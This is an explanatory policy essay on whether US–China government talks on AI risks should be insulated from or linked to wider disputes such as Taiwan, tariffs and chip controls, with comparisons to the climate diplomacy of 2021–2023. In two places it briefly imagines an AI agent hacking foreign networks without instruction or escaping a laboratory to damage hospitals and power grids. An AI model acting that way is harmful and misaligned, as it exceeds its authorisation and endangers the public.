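# Compartmentalizing US–China AI safety talks or linking them to the wider relationship

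## What the AI talks are, and what linking or insulating them means

The United States and China make most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and their governments have discussed its dangers since November 2023, with one long interruption. They also disagree over Taiwan, tariffs, sanctions and computer chips. If one of those disputes turns into a crisis, officials in both capitals will have to decide whether the talks about AI accidents should continue during it, a question they have not yet seriously faced.

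An accident in this sense could be an AI agent (a program that acts on its own over many steps) breaking into another country's computers without being told to. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned that a government could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter AI Safety in China. That mistake is easiest to make when armed forces are already on alert, which is the plainest reason for keeping the talks going in a crisis. But a government that promises to keep talking whatever happens gives up one way of showing anger. China showed its anger this way in August 2022, when it halted climate talks and several military ones after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

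### Insulation and linkage

*Compartmentalization*, or insulation, means continuing to cooperate on one issue regardless of disputes on others. American and Chinese officials would be compartmentalizing if they held a scheduled call about a runaway AI agent in the same week that their navies faced each other in the Taiwan Strait.

*Linkage* means making conduct on one issue depend on conduct on another. It has three main forms.

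*Conditional linkage* means saying that cooperation on any issue depends on the general state of relations. For example, a Chinese diplomat might tell the Americans that testing AI models for dangerous abilities is a fine subject, but that Beijing will take it up once Washington stops treating China as an enemy.

*Retaliatory suspension* means stopping talks on one issue to punish conduct on another. For example, China might cancel the next round of AI talks two days after Washington approves a missile sale to Taiwan.

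*Bargain linkage* means trading a concession on one issue for a specific concession on another. For example, China might offer to report serious AI incidents within a day if the United States lets Chinese companies buy a faster chip.

The forms of linkage differ most clearly in how stalled talks can restart. In a bargain, one side asks for a concession, and the other can make it or refuse. Retaliation usually responds to something that can't be undone, such as a visit or a completed sale, so talks resume when the punishing government decides it has made its point. Under conditional linkage, no single act will restart the talks, because nobody has said how good relations must be. In practice, governments shift from one form to another, and a suspension that begins as punishment for an arms sale can become a general complaint about the relationship.

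Insulating the talks takes both governments, since either one can link them to the wider relationship on its own. Insulation is also very hard to observe while relations are improving, because the talks would then have continued under any policy. The official AI talks of 2026 all took place during a run of friendly summits, so they are weak evidence of insulation.

All of this concerns *official talks*, which are meetings between governments, also called Track I. *Track II* is unofficial dialogue between experts, often with their governments' knowledge. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, convenes Track II meetings between American and Chinese AI specialists. These meetings cannot commit either government to anything, but they don't automatically stop when a government walks out of official talks.

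### The disputes that could spill over

Taiwan is the dispute most likely to stop everything else. Beijing claims the self-governing island as Chinese territory, and Chinese leaders put it first among the country's "core interests" because they see it as a matter of sovereignty and national unity, on which they say they cannot compromise. American arms sales are a regular source of conflict. In September 2026 a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to an issue brief by the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research institute. President Donald Trump had by then called such sales "a very good negotiating chip" with China. He was using the language of bargain linkage on the subject where Beijing is least flexible, though other American officials insisted that policy on Taiwan had not changed. Taiwan reportedly took up a good deal of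 the leaders' private talks in Beijing in May 2026, but the White House left it out of its published account, as The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* noted, so the two governments' announcements are a poor guide to what they discussed.

A truce limits the tariffs the two countries charge each other, and both governments plan to cut duties on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Sanctions also cause friction. Washington restricts dealings with many Chinese companies and some officials, and Beijing has built up its own sanctions lists.

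Chips are the issue closest to the subject of the AI talks, because companies need advanced AI chips to train the models whose risks the two sides discuss. US *chip export controls* limit Chinese buyers' ability to buy or access these chips. The US Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The new measures cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

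### The official talks since 2023

The official record begins on 15 November 2023, when President Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Foreign ministry and State Department officials dominated that summit and the one a year later, and only a handful of trade officials attended, Lora Saalman and Fei Su write in *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

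The promised talks met once under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. Each side issued its own account afterwards, and neither reported a concrete agreement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as mostly "setting up the table". *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) gives a blunter explanation, that the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese had sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Singer gives an American account and is arguing for a narrow agenda that leaves chips out, but if he is right, China was trying to link AI safety to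 chips at the first session.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the only substantive commitment on AI from the Biden years, and it included no procedure for checking that either side honours it.

The two governments had agreed to hold a second round of official talks after Geneva, but Biden left office in January 2025 before it took place, and the next official session came twenty-eight months after the first. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called so long a gap in talks between the two leading AI powers remarkable. Some Chinese experts had asked for official talks to resume, including Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences at Davos in January 2026. Neither government announced that it was stopping AI talks to punish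 the other, so the gap does not look like a retaliatory suspension. A change of American president and the two sides' different aims at the first meeting may be enough to explain it. But outsiders would have seen the same gap if Beijing had judged relations too poor for talks to be worthwhile.

Trump and Xi revived the talks during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, when they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed this on 19 May in very general terms. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, was more specific, saying that the talks would aim to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. He also said that they could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin.

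Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, observes that Washington presented the Beijing summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the relationship as a whole. That difference could matter a lot for the AI dialogue, because a deal can survive when others fail, but a dialogue that Chinese officials understand as part of a doctrine may improve or deteriorate with the rest of the relationship.

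Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the next session, in New York on Sunday 20 September 2026, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also took part. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, had described the planned meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump. Despite its headline, the Xinhua report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers economic and trade consultations and mentions AI only in its last sentence. Diplomats had run the Geneva meeting, but now the officials negotiating tariffs were also handling AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

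Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September and produced the fullest official texts so far. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), released late on 25 September. It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for SI incidents. *Super intelligence* is the Trump administration's name for AI. Researchers usually use the term for a machine far more capable than people at nearly everything, but in the dialogue's title it also covers ordinary AI.

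China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese text as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh. Its wording matches the American wording almost phrase for phrase, with two exceptions. The ministry placed the next exchange "in" November, where the White House had written "by". It also wrote "AI" throughout, although the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Outside the eight points, the ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which is separate from the AI channel.

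In their passages on AI, neither government promised to keep the dialogue or the channel running during a dispute, and neither defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what notice each side would owe the other. The leaders also wanted somewhat different things from the arrangement. Stan (2026) reported in *'Always under human control'* that Xi, in the Chinese readout, spoke of continuing the dialogue, jointly preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails (the American term for rules and channels meant to keep competition from turning into conflict) because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, backed the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward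 global governance".

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, during another APEC summit. By Bessent's account, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also looser. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work. Trump said that he and Xi thought guardrails were good, at least at a minimal level. Asked what he meant by minimal, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish newspaper report that drew on Reuters.

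Bessent also made the clearest American claim of insulation to date. He said competition for the lead in AI would not affect the military understanding, because a rule that a human must take part in any major operation has "nothing to do with competition". Xi attended the meeting even though chip rules had been tightened three days earlier, but this is mild evidence of insulation at best, because he had other reasons to overlook the rules. He was hosting the summit, had a fourth meeting with Trump ahead and still had tariff cuts to settle. Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could still buy under licence, as they tried to build a supply of their own.

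It is not clear whether the dialogue held a separate round in November, as the September texts suggested it would. Saalman and Su, writing on 5 November, expected a technical follow-up meeting by the end of that month. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) had also promised a "round", which suggests a meeting of officials. But the two governments' own word was "exchange", which would also cover a conversation between the presidents. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would itself advance the dialogue, according to a Reuters report that ChinaTechNews.com carried as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to trade methods for testing advanced models before release. Reuters' report on the Shenzhen meeting, carried by AsiaOne, mentions neither a separate session nor an exchange of testing methods.

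The next fixed date is in mid-December 2026, when Trump hosts the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, in Miami. He and Xi expect to meet there for the fourth time that year. Reuters lists only trade topics for their meeting: the final form of the duty cuts and the fate of the tariff truce. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on the dialogue or the incident channel will probably have to come in the two leaders' meeting, alongside the tariffs.

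## The American argument for keeping shared risks separate

Bessent's claim of insulation in November 2026 briefly restated a case that American officials had already made at length about climate change. John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, began making it on 27 January 2021, a week after Biden took office. When a reporter asked how he would bring China to the table while relations were so rocky, Kerry named some of the disputes (stolen intellectual property, access to markets, the South China Sea) and promised that they "will never be traded for anything that has to do with climate", according to the White House (2021) transcript. He called climate "a critical standalone issue" and said it was urgent to find a way to compartmentalize. He added that "we'll wait and see". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman rejected the idea the next day, as The China Project's *Beijing rejects idea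 of climate as ‘standalone issue’ in U.S.-China relations* reported.

Kerry also insisted that China do more to cut its emissions within the decade, which the Asia Society, a New York institute, describes as his other condition for working together. That demand was not linkage, because it concerned the same issue as the talks. If Washington refused to hold another round of AI talks until Beijing sent engineers, it would likewise be bargaining hard without linking AI to another issue.

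Antony Blinken, Biden's Secretary of State, applied the idea to the whole relationship in March 2021. In a speech carried by PBS's *Blinken says China poses challenge to U.S. foreign policy* (2021), he said the relationship would be "competitive when it should be, collaborative when it can be" and adversarial when necessary. This approach works only if officials can sort subjects into the right category and keep them there.

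Jonathan Pershing, Kerry's senior adviser, defended separating climate from other issues before a Senate subcommittee on 21 July 2021. In his written testimony, *Statement of Dr. Jonathan Pershing* (2021), he repeated that Washington would not trade other parts of the relationship for climate action. When Senator Mitt Romney asked whether climate and human rights could really be kept apart, Pershing answered that they are "things we can distinguish and we can separate out", according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Combating Climate Change in East Asia and the Pacific* (2021). He said the subjects to keep separate were those where the two countries were not competing head-on, such as running cities efficiently, farming practices and coping with extreme weather. Singer's advice to leave chips off the AI agenda follows the same rule.

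Blinken gave the fullest version of this argument on 26 May 2022, in a speech that the American Institute in Taiwan republished as *The Administration’s Approach to the People’s Republic of China*. "No country should withhold progress on existential transnational issues because of bilateral differences," he said. He added that cooperation was not a favour to anyone and that the United States would never give up its principles to secure it. His list of subjects for cooperation covered climate, pandemics, nuclear proliferation, drugs, food supplies and the world economy, but not AI. He discussed advanced technology under competition, and promised stronger export controls.

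By 2026 the Trump administration had moved part of AI onto the list of areas for cooperation. A few days before the New York session in September, Bessent said that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" with Beijing, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he went further, arguing that the two countries will keep competing over AI but must work together to reduce its risks and avoid misunderstandings. Blinken had treated all technology as an area of competition, whereas Bessent was trying to separate cooperation from competition within a single technology, which is harder.

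### The case, step by step

The argument begins with dangers that neither country can escape alone, because each depends on precautions that only the other can take. Kerry said that almost 90 percent of the world's emissions came from outside the United States, so Americans could go to zero tomorrow without solving the problem. China produced about 30 percent and the United States about 15. Blinken said that if Chinese emissions kept rising until 2030, the rest of the world would have to reach zero by 2035, which he called impossible. The equivalent for AI is an agent that escapes from a laboratory in one country and damages hospitals or power grids in the other.

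If the talks are linked to the wider relationship, any one dispute can stop them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five disputes (Taiwan, tariffs, sanctions, chips and human rights), and each has a one-in-five chance of stopping the talks in any given year. If the disputes are independent, the chance that the talks last the year is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, and the chance that they last two years is about 11 percent. In practice disputes tend to escalate together, since a crisis over Taiwan would probably bring sanctions and chip rules with it. Interruptions would then be rarer than this calculation suggests, but they would come when a government is most likely to mistake an AI accident for an attack.

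Linkage also invites threats. If Beijing knows that Washington badly wants a channel, it can ask for something in return for keeping the channel open, and the reverse is also true. Kerry tried to make such threats useless by promising never to trade other issues for climate.

This is the weakest step in the argument, because refusing to make concessions discourages a government from using the talks as a bargaining chip but does much less to stop it from suspending them in retaliation. A government that cancels talks to show anger has done so by cancelling them, whether or not the other side offers anything to restart them.

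American officials concluded from these steps that neither government should use talks on shared risks to win concessions or withdraw from them as a punishment. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has argued against bargaining over AI safety in particular. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the meetings should be regular because the two governments need a habit of talking before an AI crisis comes.

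### What the case takes for granted

The argument assumes that both governments fear the danger about equally. On climate this was partly true. Kerry told Chinese leaders in Tianjin in September 2021 that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon" (Stanway, 2021, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*). In the same report, Alex Wang, a climate expert at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that Chinese leaders say they cut emissions because it benefits China. If so, he said, tension with Washington should not slow them down. That would be reassuring about emissions, but it would also mean that China loses very little by walking out of climate talks with the Americans.

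Trump and Xi have publicly described different fears about AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a news report on the Washington summit, notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stressed human control. Bessent said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks' office website. He also told CNBC that he doubted there would be any AI talks with China if China were in the lead, as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported. An official who thinks this way sees the talks as acceptable while the US is ahead, and could come to see them as too risky if its lead shrank.

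The two governments seem to share one narrower fear, the misuse of powerful models, which both Bessent and Xi have named as a reason to talk. The American case is much stronger for that subject than for AI in general. Climate damage builds up over decades, so a few months without talks do little harm, but an AI agent could spread through foreign networks in hours, and losing contact could cause harm on the first day. The case for insulating a warning channel is therefore stronger for AI than it was for climate, even if the two leaders are less united in their alarm.

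The American case also depends on the talks having little symbolic value, since a government that wants to show displeasure will look for something people notice. Kerry's climate talks were prominent. By early 2022 he had held more than 20 virtual meetings with his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, according to the Asia Society, and had been to China repeatedly, while only one other senior American official had gone at all. Washington had kept climate apart from its disputes so successfully that climate became one of the most valuable things Beijing could take away. Keeping an issue separate can make it a target in this way whenever the rest of a relationship is in bad shape.

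The AI dialogue is prominent for a different reason. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs at the September summit and led its headline with the AI channel, ahead of trade and military contacts. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi described a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the two sides agreed to write an action plan for it, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). If Chinese officials present the AI dialogue as a product of that relationship, cancelling the dialogue would be an obvious way to signal that relations had worsened. Cancelling a telephone line between technical staff would send a much weaker signal.

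Finally, the argument depends on lasting support in the United States. A reporter asked Kerry in January 2021 how other countries could trust American promises after Trump had left the Paris climate agreement. Kerry predicted that markets would move so far in the next four years that no later politician could undo the change. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Li Shuo of Greenpeace had told reporters in 2021 that Chinese officials saw a wide gap between what Americans preached and what they did, according to CNN's *The US and China can't get along*.

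Congress was divided as well. In July 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill on competition with China by 26 votes to 20 without any Republican votes, Zengerle (2021) reported in *U.S. House committee advances China bill without Republican backing*. Republicans objected to some of its climate provisions and thought it too soft on Beijing. The AI dialogue starts with an advantage, because a Republican president agreed to it. But in June 2026 Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, described the AI race as a contest between an American superhero and a Chinese supervillain. After the Shenzhen summit, analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed shifting politics in Washington among the threats to the truce.

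### How Washington has cut off contact itself

American governments have often done what Blinken said no country should do. On 5 June 1989, the day after Chinese troops crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square, President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales to China and visits between the two countries' military leaders. Later that month he halted high-level contact more generally. In February 1990 Congress wrote many of the sanctions into law and added a suspension of civil nuclear cooperation. High-level military visits did not resume until late 1993. But Bush secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to Beijing in July 1989 because he wanted to stay in contact with the Chinese leadership despite the public sanctions.

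The Wolf Amendment has lasted much longer. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia angry about Chinese espionage and human rights abuses, put it into a spending law in April 2011. It barred NASA from using its money to work bilaterally with China unless Congress specifically allowed it, and Congress has repeated the restriction in later spending laws. The amendment also covered the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios now runs. John Holdren, who ran it in 2011, took part in talks with Chinese officials that May anyway. The Government Accountability Office, which checks federal spending for Congress, concluded that his office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on them.

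The Wolf Amendment is closer to conditional linkage than to a suspension, because no single Chinese act would end it, but it has allowed some safety work. In 2021 NASA exchanged orbital data with China's space agency to keep their spacecraft from colliding around Mars. The exchange was small, technical and obviously useful to both sides, and it got little attention outside the space industry.

Other suspensions followed specific disputes. In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to RIMPAC, a large naval exercise off Hawaii, because of China's military construction in the South China Sea. In July 2020 Trump ordered an end to Fulbright academic exchanges with China as part of his response to Beijing's national security law in Hong Kong.

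The most awkward case for the Biden administration came on 3 February 2023, eight months after Blinken's speech, when he postponed a trip to Beijing hours before departure because a Chinese surveillance balloon was drifting over the United States. Biden and Xi had agreed on the visit in Bali the previous November, partly to follow up on climate, health and food security, which were among the shared risks. Blinken could fairly say that he had delayed a visit without closing a channel, and he met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks later. But he did not reach Beijing until June. The Trump administration linked a shared risk to trade more openly in 2025, when it put tariffs on Chinese goods over fentanyl, even though Blinken had listed drugs as an area for cooperation.

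In these cases, Washington has fairly consistently cut off the contacts it thought Beijing valued, such as official visits, military exchanges and access to NASA, and tried to protect the ones it wanted for itself. Compartmentalization could easily look to Beijing like a request to insulate the subjects Washington favours.

### American critics

Some critics say the subjects cannot be separated at all. At a 2021 hearing, Michael McCaul, then the leading Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Kerry that climate and human rights were "intertwined" because China dominated the supply of solar panels and made some of them with forced labour in Xinjiang. Kerry agreed that this was a problem, according to the committee's *McCaul Warns Kerry CCP Human Rights Abuses Cannot be Compartmentalized*. Romney pressed Pershing on the same point in the Senate. The International Campaign for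 Tibet (2021), an advocacy group, objected in testimony to Congress that governments were conveniently treating the environment and human rights as separate issues.

Pershing told Romney that the United States could set standards for the panels it bought and help to build factories elsewhere. Congress did much of the first. A law signed in December 2021 presumes that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour and blocks them unless the importer can show otherwise. It took effect in June 2022, while the climate talks were still running, and Beijing did not stop them over it. This supports Pershing, because Washington fought the dispute with a trade law and left the talks alone. It also supports the critics on one point, because the law made some solar panels harder to import and so put human rights ahead of cheaper clean power. Chips play a similar part in AI, because both the danger and the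 rivalry depend on them.

Other critics think that separation gives Beijing leverage without its having to give anything in return. Time reported that Kerry's remarks in January 2021 were an attempt to calm fears that Biden would make concessions on other issues to get a climate deal. Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College and Gabriel Collins of Rice University made the critics' argument in spring 2021 in a Foreign Affairs essay, *Competition With China Can Save the Planet*. In their view, Chinese leaders knew that no global climate effort could work without China and were using this to advance other interests. They recommended pressure instead of partnership.

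If Washington announces that it will never walk out of talks on a shared risk, and Beijing makes no such promise, Beijing gains leverage because it can threaten to leave without worrying that the Americans will leave first. American officials may then soften a sanctions announcement or delay an arms sale to protect the next meeting. This could happen without any bargain between the two governments, and outsiders would find it almost impossible to prove.

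Kerry's answer was that Beijing gains no leverage from the talks if Washington refuses to make concessions for them. That is right about open bargains, and he repeated the refusal often enough that Beijing must have heard it. But it does not address the risk that Washington will quietly hold back on other issues to protect the talks, and it gives no protection against a government that wants only to punish. The critics' remedy has a drawback too, because if Washington reserves the right to walk out, American anger could also stop the talks, and an AI warning line would have to survive anger from both governments.

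## Beijing's argument that cooperation depends on the whole relationship

China's foreign ministry answered Kerry within a day. On 28 January 2021 a reporter from CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, quoted his promise never to trade other issues for climate and asked Zhao Lijian, a ministry spokesman, to respond. Zhao said that China was ready to work with the Americans on climate, and recalled the two countries' joint work on the Paris Agreement. But he said that cooperation in specific areas, "unlike flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill", depended on relations as a whole. He also said that nobody should expect China's support in world affairs while blatantly interfering in its domestic affairs, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021* (2021). The next reporter asked about Blinken's description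 of China's conduct in Xinjiang as genocide, which may have been the kind of dispute Zhao had in mind.

This is the plainest form of conditional linkage. Chinese officials have repeated it ever since, making more than one argument at a time.

### From the greenhouse to the oasis

Beijing made this argument at greatest length in Tianjin on 26 July 2021, when Vice Foreign Minister Xie Feng gave US Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman two lists. One set out American "wrongdoings" that had to stop, including visa restrictions on Communist Party members, sanctions on Chinese officials, pressure on Chinese companies and the request to extradite Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the telecoms company Huawei, whom Canadian police had arrested in 2018. The other raised individual cases, such as students whose visa applications Washington had rejected. The Diplomat's *During Latest Exchange,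 China Presents US With 2 Lists of Grievances* (2021) noted that Beijing had released only a summary of the lists, and compared them with the grievances it had earlier presented to Australia. In both cases, China expected the other side to do all the work of repairing relations.

Wang Yi, then foreign minister, added three "bottom lines" the same day: the United States must not try to subvert China's political system, obstruct its development or infringe its sovereignty. On development, he urged Washington to remove all its unilateral sanctions, high tariffs and "technology blockade" as soon as possible, according to China's Foreign Ministry (*Wang Yi*, 2021).

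The demand about development matters most for AI. Washington did not impose its broad controls on advanced chips until October 2022, but they plainly fall under what Wang described. Wang probably didn't mean the bottom lines as literal preconditions for contact. If he had, none of the official AI talks since Geneva could have taken place. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman* (2021), he also told Sherman that the two sides should manage their differences "via constant dialogues". He seems to have been setting terms for a good relationship, and perhaps for cooperation, while remaining open to talks.

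Five weeks later Kerry came to Tianjin for climate talks, and Wang spoke to him by video link. Wang said the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis", but an oasis surrounded by deserts would turn to desert "sooner or later". He quoted a proverb that whoever tied the bell should untie it, and referred Kerry again to the lists and the bottom lines, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021). Even so, Wang said his side was willing to accept the two weeks of quarantine that China's pandemic rules required of everyone who met Kerry's team, according to CGTN's *Improved China-U.S. ties needed for climate change cooperation* (2021), a report by the state broadcaster's international channel.

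In November 2021 the two governments issued a joint declaration on climate at the United Nations conference in Glasgow. It was Beijing's most important climate agreement with the Biden administration up to that point, and Beijing signed it with nearly all of its stated demands unmet. Washington had dealt with one prominent item on the lists, since Meng had flown home in September after reaching a deal with American prosecutors, but the tariffs, the technology restrictions and most of the sanctions were still in place.

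For a few months in 2022, Beijing sounded as if it might accept the American view. In March Qin Gang, then China's ambassador in Washington, told an energy forum that climate cooperation could bring "positive energy" to the relationship, which would make it a cause of better relations as well as a result. The Diplomat's *With Kerry in Beijing, China Signals It Will Go Its Own Way* (2023) took this as a sign that Beijing was considering a separate track for climate. But in August 2022 China halted the climate talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

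When Kerry returned to Beijing in July 2023, Wang went back to the earlier position in milder words. He said climate cooperation had great potential but needed the support of the two peoples and a suitable "general environment" in US–China relations. He then said he hoped Washington would handle the Taiwan question properly, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese diplomat meets US special presidential envoy for climate* (2023).

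### Feasibility, fairness and leverage

Wang's oasis image was a forecast that cooperation would dry up if the wider relationship deteriorated. This might happen for ordinary reasons. Officials need their leaders' permission to travel, share data and sign agreements, and leaders give it less readily when the public is angry and colleagues suspect the other side's motives. Scientists hold back too, since contact with foreigners may later count against them. Sometimes the subject of cooperation also overlaps with the subject of a dispute. Experts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *Senior Chinese officials talk to Kerry, ‘show sincerity’ on climate* (2023) said that climate cooperation involves supply chains and clean-energy technology, and concluded that it could advance only if the United States stopped trying to contain Chinese industry. The overlap is at least as large in AI, where a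 joint method for testing a model might reveal something about how a laboratory built it.

The greenhouse remark contains both this feasibility argument and one about fairness. Xie made the fairness argument most bluntly after meeting Sherman, when he asked, "Do bad things and get good results. How is that ever possible?" (Zhang 2021, *US urged to enhance ties during talks*). He also called the collaborative part of Blinken's formula for the relationship "just an expediency". Zhao complained that Washington wanted help on climate, Iran and North Korea while it harmed China's interests.

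The fairness argument is persuasive only to the extent that cooperation is help China gives to America. It had some force on Iran and North Korea, because Washington was more worried than Beijing about both countries' nuclear programmes. It is weaker on climate change, which Zhao himself had called a common challenge for humanity. When Blinken said in 2022 that climate cooperation is not a favour, he directly addressed the fairness argument but not the argument about feasibility. A system of AI warnings would be even harder to describe as a favour, since each side would receive warnings as well as send them.

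Chinese officials do not say publicly that they withhold cooperation as leverage. Erickson and Collins accused them of doing so, and the official statements are consistent with that accusation, because nearly all of them end with something Washington should do. The Diplomat's 2023 article interpreted Wang's hopes about Taiwan and American policy as, in effect, his conditions for engagement.

The same sentence in an official summary can reflect any of the three arguments, so Beijing's actions are the best way to tell them apart.

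If feasibility were the real reason, contacts would thin out gradually and without an announcement, on subjects that Beijing cares about as well as those that Washington cares about. Unofficial meetings would suffer alongside official ones. The talks would also return slowly as relations improved, without any single concession to restart them. Some of this happened in 2023. Blinken and Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, visited Beijing before Kerry did, and The Diplomat concluded that the general thaw had made the climate talks possible. Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, also expected climate cooperation to depend on stable relations. Beijing had "explicitly resisted" insulating it, she wrote in CSIS's *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry's Visit to China*. But in August 2022, Beijing chose when to suspend talks and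 named the ones it was ending. A poor political climate may explain why a government is tempted to do that, but the government still decides whether to do it.

If fairness were the reason Beijing suspends cooperation, it would resume cooperation when the harm stopped, not in return for an unrelated favour. It would also accept the same treatment from others, but its record on this is poor. As The Diplomat pointed out, China often asks its neighbours to set disputes aside so that the rest of the relationship can continue. It has asked this of India over their land border and of Southeast Asian countries over the South China Sea. After a deadly clash on the Indian border in June 2020, Indian ministers replied that relations could not be normal while the border was not. That is very close to what Wang told Kerry, except that this time China was the one asking to keep cooperation separate from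 the dispute. Beijing seems to link issues when it feels injured but to want them kept separate when another government does. Washington is no more consistent, but Beijing's inconsistency weakens the claim that it is acting on a general principle of fairness.

A government seeking leverage would withhold what the other side visibly wanted, keep the contacts it wanted itself, and restore what it had withheld in exchange for something specific. The clearest sign of this motive would be a demand unrelated to the original complaint.

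A government may withhold what the other side asked for because it feels unfairly treated or because it wants leverage, and the two motives are easy to confuse. Beijing's motive would be easier to identify if Washington stopped asking. Beijing would continue to stay away if it felt wronged, but if it wanted leverage, it would gain nothing from its absence and would either return or find something else to withhold. The AI talks are a promising place to watch for this difference because American officials have not been consistently eager for them.

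### Strategic stability and the AI dialogue

When relations improved in 2026, Chinese officials and state media made the same argument in more positive terms. After the May summit, People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026) under Zhong Sheng, a pen name it often uses for its views on foreign policy. The commentary described joint work on AI as a way of carrying out what the two presidents had agreed. It also called for AI cooperation "on the basis of mutual respect" and criticized American chip restrictions, investment controls and rules on cloud computing as artificial barriers to cooperation. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) reported that in July Lin Jian, another foreign ministry spokesman, also presented AI as a matter of implementing the leaders' consensus.

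The September summit produced the fullest version of this argument. The first of eight points in China's list of results, published by Xinhua, commits both countries to a relationship of "strategic stability" based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Two days after the list appeared, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether the AI dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo said China saw the United Nations as the main channel for that. He then described talking to the Americans about AI as "integral to the vision" of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Wang had argued in 2021 that cooperation could not survive outside a good relationship, and Guo now presented the AI dialogue as part of one.

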